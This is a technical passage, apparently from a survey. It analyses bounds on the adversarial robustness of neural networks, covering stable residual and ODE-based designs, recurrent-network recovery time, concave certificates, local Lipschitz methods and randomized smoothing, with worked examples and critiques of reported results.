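xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + h·g(xₖ).

For x′ = −x, starting from 1 with h = 0.1, the first two steps give 0.9 and 0.81. After ten steps the result is 0.349, while the exact solution is 0.368.

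The same formula describes a residual block whose inner layers compute h·g. A network of N such blocks therefore takes N Euler steps, and g can differ from block to block. In *Dynamical systems-based neural networks with increased robustness*, Murari and Sherry trace this view to a 2017 proposal by Weinan E.

As we saw, the gain of a residual block is at most 1 plus the gain of its inner layers. If g has gain M, this bound is 1 + hM, so after N blocks the difference between two runs satisfies ‖d_N‖ ≤ (1 + hM)^N·‖d₀‖. Sherry, Celledoni and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Stable Neural Networks using Convex Analysis and ODEs*, point out that bounding the gain of the inner layers can't guarantee anything better than this exponential growth. Zhang and Schaeffer (2018), in *Forward Stability of ResNet and Its Variants*, derive a similar bound for a network with infinitely many thin layers.

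The bound can be very loose because it depends only on the size of g's response, not its direction. The rules g(x) = x and g(x) = −x both have M = 1, so with h = 0.1 and 100 blocks, the bound is 13,781 for both. This is exact for g(x) = x, but g(x) = −x shrinks every difference to 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.000027, of its original size, so the bound is about 500 million times too large.

*A Learning Stability Profile for Finite-Dimensional Learning Dynamics* (2025) takes the direction into account. Suppose that a small change v in the state always changes g by a vector w with w·v ≤ −m‖v‖² and ‖w‖ ≤ M‖v‖, so that g pushes back against the change with a strength of at least m. Expanding the square gives

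‖v + hw‖² ≤ (1 − 2hm + h²M²)·‖v‖².

The step is contractive whenever h is below 2m/M². For example, when m = 0.5, M = 1 and h = 0.1, the squared gain of each block is at most 0.91, so 100 blocks shrink differences to less than 1% of their original size.

The step size matters because Euler's method can add instability that the differential equation doesn't have. The equation x′ = (−x₂, x₁) rotates every state around the origin and preserves the distances between states. But each Euler step moves along a straight line and increases those distances by a factor of √(1 + h²). With h = 0.1, 100 steps increase them by 64%.

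### Steps that never push two states apart

Blocks with ReLU usually have m = 0, since some changes affect only units that are switched off. The formula above then gives 1 + h²M², which is more than 1. A different design avoids this problem by using the same weight matrix twice:

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − hWᵀσ(Wxₖ + b).

This step is nonexpansive if h‖W‖² is at most 2 and σ never decreases and has a slope of at most 1. The proof compares two runs:

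1. Let d be the difference between the two states, p = Wd the difference entering the activation and q the difference leaving it. The new difference is d − hWᵀq.
2. Since d·(Wᵀq) = (Wd)·q = p·q, the squared length of the new difference is ‖d‖² − 2h(p·q) + h²‖Wᵀq‖².
3. As in LipSDP, the slope restriction gives p·q ≥ ‖q‖².
4. Since ‖Wᵀq‖ ≤ ‖W‖·‖q‖, the squared length is at most ‖d‖² − h(2 − h‖W‖²)·‖q‖².

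If h‖W‖² is at most 2, the subtracted term is never negative, so the difference can't grow. This limit can't be raised. For example, with one active ReLU unit and hW² = 3, the step multiplies every difference by 1 − 3 = −2, doubling its size.

Sherry and colleagues reach the same result using convex functions, which are bowl-shaped. The vector Wᵀσ(Wx + b) is the gradient of such a function, so each step moves downhill. Two points moving down the same bowl don't get farther apart unless the steps are long enough to overshoot. Sherry and colleagues also show that the step is ½-averaged, as ReLU is, if h‖W‖² is at most 1.

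Zhang and Schaeffer use this design with h = 1 in their ResNet-S network and impose the same condition, ‖W‖ ≤ √2. They add another bias and a ReLU after each step, neither of which can enlarge a difference, so their limit on the network's sensitivity doesn't depend on the number of residual blocks. During training, however, they only penalise large weights, which doesn't guarantee that every matrix satisfies ‖W‖ ≤ √2.

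ResNet-S was tested only on image classification, and with random noise instead of attacks. On CIFAR-10, a 38-layer network's accuracy fell from 89.0% to 85.7% under weak noise and to 59.9% under stronger noise. Random noise seldom points in the most harmful direction, so these results are weak evidence of how the network would perform in the worst case.

Sherry and colleagues enforce the condition more directly. If training raises h‖W‖² above 2, they divide the step into enough shorter steps to satisfy the limit again. For example, a block with h = 1 and ‖W‖² = 5 becomes three steps of length ⅓ with the same weights. This makes the network deeper without adding weights.

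They tested adversarial attacks on CIFAR-10 classifiers and also trained networks to remove noise and blur from images. Removing noise is a regression task in which the network predicts the value of every pixel. Murari and Sherry report that the constrained network removes noise about as well as strong unconstrained ones, and that applying it repeatedly leads to a stable image, while an unconstrained network diverges. They describe the loss of accuracy on clean data as an open problem for robust networks in general.

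### Combining contractive and expansive layers

In *Dynamical systems' based neural networks*, Celledoni, Murari and colleagues (2022) alternate contractive steps with steps that may enlarge differences, and choose step sizes that keep the whole network nonexpansive.

Their contractive step has the form above, with leaky ReLU and a matrix that satisfies WᵀW = I. If the smaller slope of the activation is a, then m = a and M = 1, so the gain is at most √(1 − 2ha + h²). They use a = 0.5. For h = 0.5 the gain is then at most 0.866, so this step can offset some expansion in another step x + h₂σ(Qx + r), where r is a bias. If ‖Q‖ ≤ 1, the gain of that second step is at most 1 + h₂, so the two steps together are nonexpansive for any h₂ up to about 0.155.

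This condition is stricter than necessary. The contractive step multiplies a difference by the symmetric matrix I − hWᵀDW, where D is diagonal, with slopes between a and 1. The eigenvalues of the full matrix lie between 1 − h and 1 − ha, so for h = 0.5 the gain is at most 0.75. In the expansive step, h₂ could then be as large as 0.333, more than twice what the condition allows.

Celledoni and colleagues tested the idea on a small task, using ten residual layers to classify points in a plane. Networks with both kinds of step reached a median accuracy of 98%, compared with 97.3% for networks with only contractive steps. Their median total time, the sum of all step sizes, was 1.84 instead of 19.82. On CIFAR-10, the constrained networks withstood ten-step ℓ2 PGD attacks better than an ordinary residual network with about twice as many parameters. The researchers also fitted regression functions,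 including one that predicts the next state of an epidemic, but they didn't attack those networks.

### Attacks on the starting state and on every step

In the networks so far, the input x₀ is the starting state, so an attacker can create a difference only at the beginning. A recurrent network receives a new input uₖ at every step, and an attacker may be able to change all of them. Let dₖ now stand for the size of the difference between the two states. Suppose that one step multiplies an existing difference by at most ρ, and that changing the current input by ε adds at most bε. (Here b is a number that measures the effect of the input, not a bias.) Then

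dₖ₊₁ ≤ ρdₖ + bε.

After two steps, this gives d₂ ≤ ρ²d₀ + ρbε + bε. Each further step multiplies everything so far by ρ and adds another bε. Summing the geometric series gives, for any ρ other than 1,

d_N ≤ ρ^N·d₀ + bε(1 − ρ^N)/(1 − ρ).

For ρ = 1 the limit is d₀ + Nbε. The following table uses b = 0.2, ε = 0.1 and d₀ = 0.1:

| ρ | From the starting state, N = 20 | From the inputs, N = 20 | Total, N = 20 | Total, N = 100 |
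|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.012 | 0.176 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 2.1 |
| 1.05 | 0.265 | 0.661 | 0.93 | 65 |

With ρ = 0.9, the effect of the starting state fades and the effect of the inputs never exceeds bε/(1 − ρ) = 0.2, however long the sequence is. With ρ = 1.05, both effects grow exponentially. The prediction changes by at most d_N times the gain of the output layer, and the earlier formulas convert this bound into a limit on the rise in loss.

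The budget in this calculation applies to each input separately. If the attacker must instead share an ℓ2 budget of 0.1 among all 20 inputs, the inputs' contribution for ρ = 0.9 falls from 0.176 to at most 0.046.

Control theorists call the general version of this property incremental input-to-state stability. It requires that for any two runs,

d_t ≤ β(d₀, t) + γ(largest input difference so far).

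The function β grows with the initial difference and falls to zero over time, while γ is zero when the inputs are identical and grows with the difference between them. In the example with ρ = 0.9, β(d₀, t) = 0.9ᵗ·d₀ and γ(ε) = 2ε.

### When contraction erases the input

In a deep network that receives its input only at the start, contraction shrinks the differences between ordinary inputs along with the changes made by an attack. If every layer has a gain of at most 0.9, then 100 layers shrink both an attack and the difference between a small house and a large one to less than 0.003% of their original size. The network then predicts almost the same price for every house, which makes it nearly useless.

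Scaling up the output doesn't help, because an output layer that multiplies by 37,650 to undo the shrinkage of 100 layers would enlarge the effect of an attack by the same factor. Nonexpansive layers with a gain of exactly 1 avoid this problem because they can preserve differences at any depth.

In the paper *NAIS-NET*, Ciccone, Gallieri and colleagues (2018) observed the effect when they trained a stable 30-layer residual network. The layers shared their weights, and the network received the image only at the start. All its units converged to zero whatever the image was, and it failed to learn to recognise handwritten digits.

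### Feeding the input to every stage

NAIS-Net avoids this by supplying the input u again at every stage:

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + hσ(Axₖ + Bu + b), with x₀ = 0.

The starting state is fixed, so d₀ = 0 and an attacker can act only through u. As the number of stages grows, the state settles at a point that still depends on the input.

The stability condition concerns the matrix I + hDA, where D contains the slopes of the activations. It describes how a small change in the state affects the next state. All its eigenvalues must have a size of at most some number ρ̄ below 1, for every state in which no activation is nearly flat. To satisfy this in a fully connected network, Ciccone and colleagues set

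A = −RᵀR − cI,

where c is a small positive constant, and shrink R during training whenever the Frobenius norm of RᵀR (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) exceeds 1 − 2c. The eigenvalues of A then lie between −(1 − c) and −c. If h = 1 and all slopes are 1, those of I + A lie between c and 1 − c. For convolutional layers, they instead fix the centre of each filter near −1 and limit the size of its other entries.

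For tanh, their main theorem limits the effect of an input change of size ε to

h‖B‖ε/(1 − ρ̄).

This is the limit of the geometric series with b = h‖B‖, and it can be large. If c = 0.01, ρ̄ can reach 0.99 even when all slopes are 1, and the limit is 100‖B‖ε.

The theorem's limit can also be loose, because it uses the smallest slope in ρ̄ and the largest slope in the effect of the input, although a unit has only one slope at a time. For a single unit with A = −1, h = 1 and slopes of at least 0.1, the limit is 10|B|ε. But a slope of s turns the old difference d into (1 − s)d + sBδ, where δ is the change in the input. This is a weighted average of d and Bδ, so a difference that starts at zero never exceeds |B|ε.

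Two more details limit the theorem's use as a certificate. It measures differences in an unspecified "suitable" norm, because small eigenvalues alone don't prevent a matrix from lengthening some vectors. An ℓ2 certificate would therefore need a conversion from that norm. For ReLU, the limit also includes a constant that doesn't shrink as the attack gets smaller.

A regression network with a single tanh block that runs until it settles, followed by a linear output layer, is just linear regression. At the settling point, Ax + Bu + b = 0, so x = −A⁻¹(Bu + b), which is a linear function of the input plus a constant. (The paper's formula lacks the minus sign and the bias.) Ciccone and colleagues therefore recommend stopping a tanh block after a finite number of stages. A ReLU block can run indefinitely and remain nonlinear.

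Ciccone and colleagues tested only image classification, without attacks. On handwritten digits, NAIS-Net reached an accuracy of 97.3%, compared with 96.7% for the best of nine residual networks. These are the results for CIFAR, where the deeper version of NAIS-Net had 540 layers:

| Network | CIFAR-10, training | CIFAR-10, test | CIFAR-100, training | CIFAR-100, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual network | 99.9% | 91.7% | 97.4% | 66.3% |
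| NAIS-Net, 108 layers | 99.4% | 91.2% | 86.9% | 65.0% |
| NAIS-Net, 540 layers | 99.5% | 91.3% | 86.9% | 66.1% |

The NAIS-Net paper reports that the network reduces the generalization gap by 33%. Measured by accuracy, this holds for the deeper version on CIFAR-100, where the gap fell from 31 to 21 percentage points, but only because training accuracy was lower. On CIFAR-10 the gap stayed at about 8 points.

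### Fixed-time stability in neural ODEs

A neural ODE replaces the stack of layers with a differential equation whose right-hand side is a neural network, and a numerical solver calculates the final state. *Ortho-ODE* (2023) calls such a network contractive if the distance between any two solutions shrinks at least exponentially over time. It warns that contraction everywhere can severely limit what the network can represent, and aims for local contraction instead. *Robust Convolution Neural ODEs via Contractivity-promoting regularization* (2025) adds a penalty during training to encourage contraction.

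In *FxTS-Net* (2024), Luo, Zou and colleagues aim for the state to reach a good value within a fixed time. Like NAIS-Net, their network starts from zero and receives information about the input throughout. For each training example, they look for a target state z\* that gives the lowest loss, and define V = ½‖z − z\*‖², where z is the current state. They then penalise the network whenever it violates

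V′ ≤ −α₁V^(1 + 1/μ) − α₂V^(1 − 1/μ),

where μ is greater than 1. The first term makes V fall quickly when the state is far from the target, and the second keeps it falling quickly nearby. If the condition holds everywhere, the state reaches its target within μπ/(2√(α₁α₂)), wherever it starts. With their best settings, μ = 2, α₁ = 10 and α₂ = 1, this is 0.993, just within the running time of 1.

According to the robustness theorem, an attacked input still leads to an output close to the correct one, but the theorem's assumptions conflict. One assumption is that the network has a finite gain. With μ = 2 and α₂ = 1, another requires the state to move towards its target at a speed of at least 0.7, however close it is. The direction must therefore reverse abruptly at the target, which is impossible with a finite gain. Other values of μ also require an infinite gain there.

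The theorem also treats V as the distance to the target, but that distance is √(2V). When V = 0.02, the distance is 0.2, so the theorem's stated limit on the output error would be ten times too small. The training penalty may still help in practice, but it doesn't guarantee a limit on the error.

All the tests were on image classification. These are the error rates on CIFAR-10 with an attack budget of 8/255:

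| Network | No attack | FGSM | BIM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 18.4% | 49.4% | 35.3% | 37.6% |
| Neural ODE | 17.6% | 49.9% | 37.1% | 38.2% |
| LyaNet | 17.5% | 44.2% | 27.1% | 38.3% |
| FxTS-Net | 16.2% | 37.4% | 19.2% | 36.0% |

LyaNet is an earlier neural ODE that aims for exponential convergence. FGSM attacks in a single step, while BIM and PGD take many. Here BIM and PGD both caused fewer errors than FGSM, even on the undefended ResNet-18, although a well-tuned attack with many steps should cause at least as many errors as one with a single step. The attacks were therefore probably far from the worst case. Luo and colleagues improved on the ordinary neural ODE by only about two percentage points under PGD.

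### Recovery time in recurrent networks

The LSTM (long short-term memory) is a recurrent network with gates that control how much of its stored state it keeps at each step. The effect of a false sensor reading can remain in this state and distort later predictions. Yoshihara, Yamamoto and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing AI System Resiliency*, study how long this lasts. They define the recovery time as the time from the end of a disturbance until the prediction stays within a chosen distance of what it would have been without the disturbance.

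Yoshihara and colleagues calculate a two-by-two matrix for each layer from the norms of its weights and the largest values that its gates and states can reach. If the eigenvalues of each matrix are below 1 in magnitude, the network has incremental input-to-state stability, and the function β gives an upper limit on the recovery time. The limit depends only on the weights, so it holds for every input sequence in the permitted range. They also tighten the ranges of the gates and states repeatedly, which reduced the largest eigenvalue by 32% on average in 20 random networks.

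Their main experiment was a regression task. An LSTM predicted the next water levels in two connected tanks from the current levels and the control signal. To test recovery, they added a false pulse to both level readings for 11 steps. They compared ordinary training with two alternatives, adding random pulses to the training data and penalising large eigenvalues:

| Measure | Ordinary training | Random pulses of up to 10 | Eigenvalue penalty |
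|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error, no pulse | 0.007 | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| Recovery time, pulse of 1 | 21.31 | 4.49 | 0.86 |
| Recovery time, pulse of 9 | 24.39 | 4.90 | 1.04 |
| Proved limit on recovery time | none | none | 19.32 |
| Largest deviation, pulse of 1 | 0.03 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Largest deviation, pulse of 9 | 1.23 | 5.88 | 2.80 |

The recovery times are probably in units of simulated time, with 100 steps per unit. The penalty made recovery more than 20 times as fast but somewhat increased the error on clean data. The proved limit was about 19 times the longest recovery measured, although these few pulses may not include the worst case.

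The largest deviation, however, was greater with the penalty than with ordinary training, and seven times as large for a pulse of 1. This is probably because a network with a shorter memory relies more on its current reading. The simple rule xₖ₊₁ = ρxₖ + (1 − ρ)uₖ, which averages past inputs, illustrates this. With ρ = 0.9, a single false reading of size 1 moves the state by 0.1, and the effect takes 22 more steps to fall below 0.01. With ρ = 0.5, the same reading moves the state by 0.5, but the effect falls below 0.01 in 6 more steps.

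A short recovery time therefore doesn't guarantee a small rise in loss. If an attacker can alter every reading, the network has no undisturbed period in which to recover, and the rise in loss depends on γ instead of β. Yoshihara and colleagues leave an explicit formula for γ to future work.

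## Bounds that follow saturation and the neighbourhood of an input

A bound based on a single gain applies the same maximum slope at every input and for every size of input change. For a tanh unit, it allows an input change of 100 to change the output by 100, although the output always lies between −1 and 1. It also counts a ReLU unit at its full slope even if no attack within the budget can switch that unit on.

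An engineer can get a tighter bound by letting it level off as the attack grows, or by calculating a separate bound for the neighbourhood of each input. They can also change the predictor itself by averaging its predictions over random noise.

### Scores that level off

For a single input, let ω(t) be the largest rise in loss that an attacker can cause by changing the input by at most t. Chu, in *Concave Certificates*, calls this the rate function. For an attack budget of ε, ω(ε) is usually too hard to compute exactly in a deep network, so Chu uses an upper bound called the adversarial score, which can be calculated layer by layer.

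A layer's score is a function F(t) that is at least as large as the output change for any two inputs at most t apart. F must never decrease and must be concave, meaning its slope never increases. The line F(t) = Lt, where L is the layer's gain, always meets these conditions.

For tanh, two inputs a distance t apart produce the largest output change when they lie on either side of zero, where the curve is steepest. The change is then

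tanh(t/2) − tanh(−t/2) = 2·tanh(t/2).

In the ℓ∞ norm, this is also the score of a whole layer of tanh units, because only the unit that changes most counts. Here it is next to the scores of two other activations with a gain of 1:

| Input change t | Tanh | 4 × sigmoid | ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0999 | 0.1000 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.93 | 3.05 | 4 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 3.95 | 10 |

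At t = 0.1, the score for tanh is less than 0.1% below the straight line, so it hardly improves on the gain. At t = 4, the score is less than half the straight line's value. ReLU never levels off for positive inputs, so its score is the straight line.

In the ℓ2 norm, an attacker can spread a change over many units and keep each of them out of saturation. The score for n tanh units is then 2√n·tanh(t/(2√n)). With 100 units and t = 4, this is 3.95, close to the straight line's value of 4.

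Some networks without tanh also benefit. Many modern networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale a list of n numbers to a roughly fixed length. Chu gives the ℓ2 score t/√(t²/(4n) + c) for this rescaling, where c is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With n = 100 and c = 0.00001, the gain is 316, because the layer greatly enlarges the numbers when they are all very small. But for t = 1 the score is only 20, because no two outputs can be more than 20 apart.

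### Combining the scores of the layers and the loss

The combined score of two layers is the later layer's score applied to the earlier layer's score. If the earlier layer's output changes by at most F₁(t), the later layer's output changes by at most F₂(F₁(t)). This combined score is also concave and never decreases, so the rule works for any number of layers.

Take the network f(x) = 5·tanh(2x). The first weight turns an input change of t into 2t, tanh turns this into at most 2·tanh(t), and the output weight raises the limit to 10·tanh(t). The network's gain is 10, which gives a limit of 10t. For a budget of 0.1, the two limits are 0.997 and 1, while for a budget of 3 they are 9.95 and 30. The score is exact in this case.

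At small distances, the score rises as steeply as the product of the layers' gains, so it improves on that product only if the attack grows large enough inside the network to reach saturation. For small attacks, a method such as LipSDP can give a tighter limit because it accounts for how the layers interact. Both limits are valid, so an engineer can calculate both and use the smaller one.

The loss has a score too. Let Γ(t) be a concave upper limit on how much the loss can rise when the residual changes by t. Chu's result for regression is that, if the target stays fixed, the loss rise is at most

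Γ(F(ε)).

For the absolute loss, Γ(t) = t, and for the Huber loss, Γ(t) = κt, so the limits Lε and κLε become F(ε) and κF(ε). The formula also covers some losses with no finite gain. The loss √|e| is infinitely steep at a residual of zero, but changing the residual by t raises the loss by at most √t. If an attack can move the prediction by at most 0.01, it can raise this loss by at most 0.1.

The squared loss has no finite Γ, for the same reason it has no finite gain. But if the residual is known, putting F(ε) into the earlier formula limits the rise in loss to 2|e|F(ε) + F(ε)². For the network above, with a residual of 0.5 and a budget of 1, this limit is 65.6, compared with 110 when using the gain.

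### A budget shared over the whole data set

So far the attacker has had a separate budget for every example. *Concave Certificates* also covers an attacker who must keep only the average change below ε, and so can leave most examples alone and change a few drastically. This is a Wasserstein budget, named after a measure of how far probability must move to turn one distribution into another. The attacker can also split an example by moving only part of its probability.

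Suppose every example has the same rate function, with no rise in loss for changes smaller than 1 and a rise of 2 for changes of 1 or more. An attacker who can change each example by at most 0.1 cannot raise the loss. If the budget of 0.1 is instead an average over all examples, the attacker can move a tenth of them by a distance of 1 and raise the average loss by 0.2.

Chu bounds the damage using the least concave majorant of the rate function, the smallest concave function that is nowhere below it. If the examples have different rate functions, Chu uses the largest of them at each distance. In this worked example, the majorant rises in a straight line from 0 at t = 0 to 2 at t = 1, then stays flat. At t = 0.1 it equals 0.2, exactly the damage the attacker achieved.

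The proof is short. Let C be the majorant and let tᵢ be the distance by which the attacker moves example i.

1. The loss on example i rises by at most C(tᵢ).
2. Because C is concave, the average of the values C(tᵢ) is at most C of the average distance.
3. The average distance is at most ε and C never decreases, so the average loss rises by at most C(ε).

This explains why adversarial scores must be concave. It also means the same score protects against both attackers, since a budget of ε for every example is a special case of an average budget of ε.

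For linear regression with squared loss, no finite limit exists under this kind of budget. Take a model with gain L and residuals of zero. The attacker moves a fraction η of the data by a distance of ε/η, so that the average distance is ε. The average squared loss then rises by

η·(Lε/η)² = L²ε²/η,

which grows without limit as η shrinks. With L = 1 and ε = 0.1, moving all the data by 0.1 raises the loss by 0.01. Moving 1% of the data by 10 raises it by 1, and moving 0.01% by 1,000 raises it by 100.

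If the attacker can't split examples, η is at least one example's share of the data set, so the rise in loss is finite but can still be very large. With 1,000 examples, using the whole budget on one of them raises the average loss by 10, a thousand times as much as dividing it equally among all of them.

One solution is to limit the root mean square of the distances instead of their average. A large move then uses up the attacker's budget in proportion to the loss it adds, because both grow with the square of the distance. The loss is at most (RMSE + Lε)², a bound that Stefansson and colleagues showed to be exact for linear models. More generally, if the budget limits the average of the distances raised to the power p, Chu shows that the loss |e|^α is bounded for linear regression only if p is at least α. The absolute loss is therefore bounded under a budget on the average distance. Another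 solution is to restrict the inputs or clip the predictions, as for the Parseval inequality.

### Gradient estimates and the Madrid test

A common shortcut is to multiply the budget by the size of the loss gradient at the original input. This first-order estimate is quick to calculate and becomes accurate as the budget shrinks to zero, but it isn't an upper limit. With squared loss and a perfect prediction, the gradient of the loss is zero, so the estimated rise is zero, but the actual rise can be as large as L²ε².

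The estimate can also miss a ReLU that is about to switch on. At (−0.05, −0.05), both hidden units of the small network are off and the gradient of the prediction is zero, but an attack of (0.1, 0) raises the prediction from 0 to 0.05. The estimate can be too high as well. For a single tanh unit at zero and an attack of size 4, it gives an output change of 4, while the true change is just under 1.

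Chu compared the adversarial score with a gradient estimate and an ordinary Lipschitz bound on a regression task. The data were 1,000 random points on the Madrid road network. A neural network with two layers of 16 tanh units learned to predict the shortest travel time to the city centre using each point's two coordinates. Chu trained it on the absolute loss and measured input changes in the ℓ2 norm.

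At a budget of 0.001, all three quantities rose as the training loss fell, so the network became more sensitive as its fit improved. The adversarial score stayed well below the Lipschitz limit and fluctuated less than the gradient estimate. It also levelled off as the budget grew from 0 to 0.001. Chu plots these results but doesn't list the values. The weights must have enlarged the input changes by a factor of thousands for saturation to appear at such small budgets.

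The test allowed changes to the targets as well as the input, so it doesn't isolate attacks on the input. Changing a travel time by 1 used only 0.0001 of the 0.001 budget, so an attacker could change it by 10. Under these rules, the score can't fall below 10, however stable the network is. Chu also didn't search for attacks in this test, so the test shows that the score improves on the Lipschitz limit but not how close the score is to the true worst case.

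### Which units can switch

An adversarial score has to hold for every input, including those where the network is steepest, whereas a local limit covers only the inputs an attacker can reach from one starting point. Avant and Morgansen (2021), in *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks*, calculate such limits by checking which units an attack can switch on.

They compare each attacked input with the original one, not with other attacked inputs. This is enough for a certificate, because the attacker always starts from the original input. Suppose that a ReLU unit receives the value a there and that an attack can change this value by at most s. The unit then multiplies the change by at most

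- 1 if a is positive
- 0 if a is −s or lower, because the unit stays off
- 1 − |a|/s if a lies between −s and 0, because the unit uses up part of the change before it switches on.

For example, if a = −0.3 and s = 0.4, the output rises by at most 0.1, a quarter of the change in the unit's input.

The calculation goes through the network one layer at a time:

1. For each unit, multiply the budget by the length of the unit's row of weights to find s.
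2. Multiply each row by its unit's factor. The spectral norm of the resulting matrix limits the local gain of the layer.
3. Multiply the budget by this limit to get the budget for the next layer. Delete the next layer's weights for every unit that must stay off.

The limit for the whole network is the product of the limits for its layers.

At the input (1, −1) with a budget of 0.1, the first hidden unit of the small network is on and the second can't switch on. The layer limits are 2 and 0.5, and their product, 1, is the true local gain. For a residual of 0.5, the certified rise in squared loss is 0.11, compared with 0.582 from the global product of spectral norms.

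At (1, 1) both units are on, and the method again gives the global product of 4.123, although the true value is 1.414, because it still assumes that the layers' worst cases always coincide. The limit can also jump when an attack is barely large enough to switch on a unit. At (1, −0.05), switching on the second unit raises the limit back to 4.123, even though the prediction still can't change by more than the size of the attack.

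Avant and Morgansen tested their method on four image classifiers, using one image for each. It increased the certified attack size about a hundredfold for a digit-recognition network, from 0.00051 to 0.052, and about elevenfold for a CIFAR-10 network, from 0.00039 to 0.0042. The attacks they found by searching were all far larger than the certified sizes, so the limits may still be very loose. As the attack budget grew, the local limits approached the global ones. The calculation took 0.1 seconds for the digit network and 52 minutes for VGG-16, which has 16 layers of weights.

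### Newer local methods

In *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, Xu and Sivaranjani first calculate the range of values that each hidden unit can receive within the budget, then use it to narrow the range of the unit's slope. A ReLU that stays on has a slope of exactly 1. A tanh unit whose input stays between 2 and 3 has a slope between 0.010 and 0.071, instead of between 0 and 1. They put these slope ranges into a matrix inequality like the one in LipSDP and solve it layer by layer, which avoids multiplying the layers' worst cases.

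At (1, 1), both slopes in the small network are fixed at 1, so the inequality can give the true local gain of 1.414. In Xu and Sivaranjani's tests, the limits for very small neighbourhoods also came close to the size of the gradient at the centre, which is the smallest value a valid limit can have.

Other methods calculate a range for every entry of the gradient across the whole neighbourhood. If the ranges are too wide, these methods split the neighbourhood into smaller pieces and repeat the calculation. According to *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025), a 2022 method of this kind by Shi and colleagues is nearly as accurate as exact integer programming and works on larger networks.

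*ExLipBaB* (Splittgerber, 2026) continues the splitting until it has the exact local gain. It applies to networks made of linear pieces, such as ReLU networks, where the gradient is constant on each piece. The local gain is therefore the largest gradient norm among the pieces that the neighbourhood touches. The algorithm keeps an upper limit on the gradient norm in each region and always splits the region with the highest limit. It discards a region when its limit falls below a gradient norm already found elsewhere.

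Like other exact methods, it can take exponential time, but stopping it early still gives valid upper and lower bounds. Splittgerber recommends it for small models that handle sensitive data and for testing faster methods.

CLEVER, a method from 2018, estimates the largest gradient in an input's neighbourhood by extrapolating from the largest gradients in random samples. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* notes that this gives tighter values but no formal guarantee, since the samples don't cover the whole neighbourhood and may miss a small steep region.

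With all the local methods, a limit calculated for one input does not guarantee anything about the next, so an engineer who wants to certify predictions while the network is in use has to repeat the calculation for each input.

### Averaging over random noise

Randomized smoothing doesn't need access to the weights. It adds random noise to the input many times, runs the network f on each noisy copy and averages the predictions. The smoothed predictor is

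g(x) = average of f(x + ξ),

where each entry of ξ comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. A small attack barely changes the distribution of the noisy inputs, so it can't change the average much unless the predictions vary widely.

Zhang and Frank turn this into a limit using the variance C of the noisy predictions f(x + ξ). They derive it with the calculus of variations, by searching for the function f that an attack would affect most, but there is a shorter proof:

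1. The attacked prediction g(x + δ) is an average over noise centred at x + δ. We can calculate it from noise centred at x if we give each noisy input a weight w, which is its probability density under the attacked noise divided by its density under the original noise.
2. The weights average 1, so g(x + δ) − g(x) is the average of (w − 1)·(f(x + ξ) − g(x)).
3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this average is at most √C times the standard deviation of w. For normal noise, the variance of w is e^(‖δ‖²/σ²) − 1.

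The prediction therefore shifts by at most

√(C·(e^(ε²/σ²) − 1)).

With C = 1, σ = 0.5 and a budget of 0.1, this is 0.202.

The limit falls if we also know the gradient G of the smoothed predictor at x. We can split f(x + ξ) − g(x) into a linear part G·ξ and a remainder that has no correlation with the noise. The linear part has variance σ²‖G‖², which leaves C − σ²‖G‖² for the remainder. Splitting w − 1 in the same way gives a linear part δ·ξ/σ² and a remainder with variance e^(‖δ‖²/σ²) − 1 − ‖δ‖²/σ². When we multiply the two sums and take the average, the linear parts contribute G·δ and the mixed terms disappear. Applying Cauchy–Schwarz to the remainders gives a maximum shift of

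ε‖G‖ + √(C − σ²‖G‖²)·√(e^(ε²/σ²) − 1 − ε²/σ²).

With a gradient norm of 0.5, the limit falls from 0.202 to 0.078. For a residual of 0.5, the certified rise in squared loss falls from 0.243 to 0.084.

The difference is so large because the variance alone leaves open a much steeper function. The remainder can't have a negative variance, so ‖G‖ is at most √C/σ, which is 2 here. A slope of 2 would shift the prediction by 0.2 over a distance of 0.1, almost the whole of the first limit. Knowing that the slope is only 0.5 rules this out. The advantage disappears once the budget is larger than the noise:

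| Budget | Limit from the variance | Limit from the variance and gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.202 | 0.078 |
| 0.25 | 0.533 | 0.304 |
| 0.5 | 1.311 | 1.071 |
| 1 | 7.321 | 7.319 |

Smoothing also limits the gain, through the inequality ‖G‖ ≤ √C/σ. If all predictions of f lie between −M and M, then C is at most M², so the gain of g is at most M/σ, however large the weights of f are. With predictions between −5 and 5 and σ = 0.5, the gain is at most 10. These limits apply only to g, so an engineer has to deploy the smoothed predictor and use its residual g(x) − y in the loss formulas.

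### Tests on images

Zhang and Frank compared their limits with α-smoothing, a 2024 method by Rekavandi and colleagues that discards the most extreme noisy predictions before averaging. In one test, a network predicted how far someone had rotated a handwritten digit. In another, a network estimated a person's age from a photograph. For each of 100 images per task, Zhang and Frank calculated the largest ℓ2 attack for which they could certify that the prediction would stay within a chosen tolerance. They used versions of their limits that also take the range of possible predictions into account, and gave each method the noise level that suited it best:

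| Task | Tolerance | α-smoothing | Variance | Variance and gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation of a digit | 10° | 0.120 | 0.090 | 0.210 |
| Age from a photograph | 6 years | 0.817 | 1.651 | 2.152 |

On the rotation task, using the gradient more than doubled the certified budget, and the result was better than α-smoothing's on 94 of the 100 images. Even so, an attack of size 0.210 is small, since spreading it evenly over the 784 pixels changes each by only 0.0075.

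The methods are not fully comparable. Zhang and Frank set a success probability of 0.9 for all of them, but for α-smoothing this is the chance that an output is acceptable, while for their own methods it is the confidence in the statistical estimates. The α-smoothing guarantee also concerns the distance from the original network's prediction, not from the smoothed prediction.

A large certified budget doesn't by itself make a predictor useful. Both tasks had their best results at a noise level of 0.75, and pixel values in the age test ranged only from 0 to 1. Noise this strong hides much of a photograph, and a network that predicted roughly the same age for everyone would be very easy to certify. On the rotation task, predictions stayed accurate. With the gradient method, 95% of the images had both a prediction within 10° of the truth and a certified budget of at least 0.15, compared with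 39% for α-smoothing.

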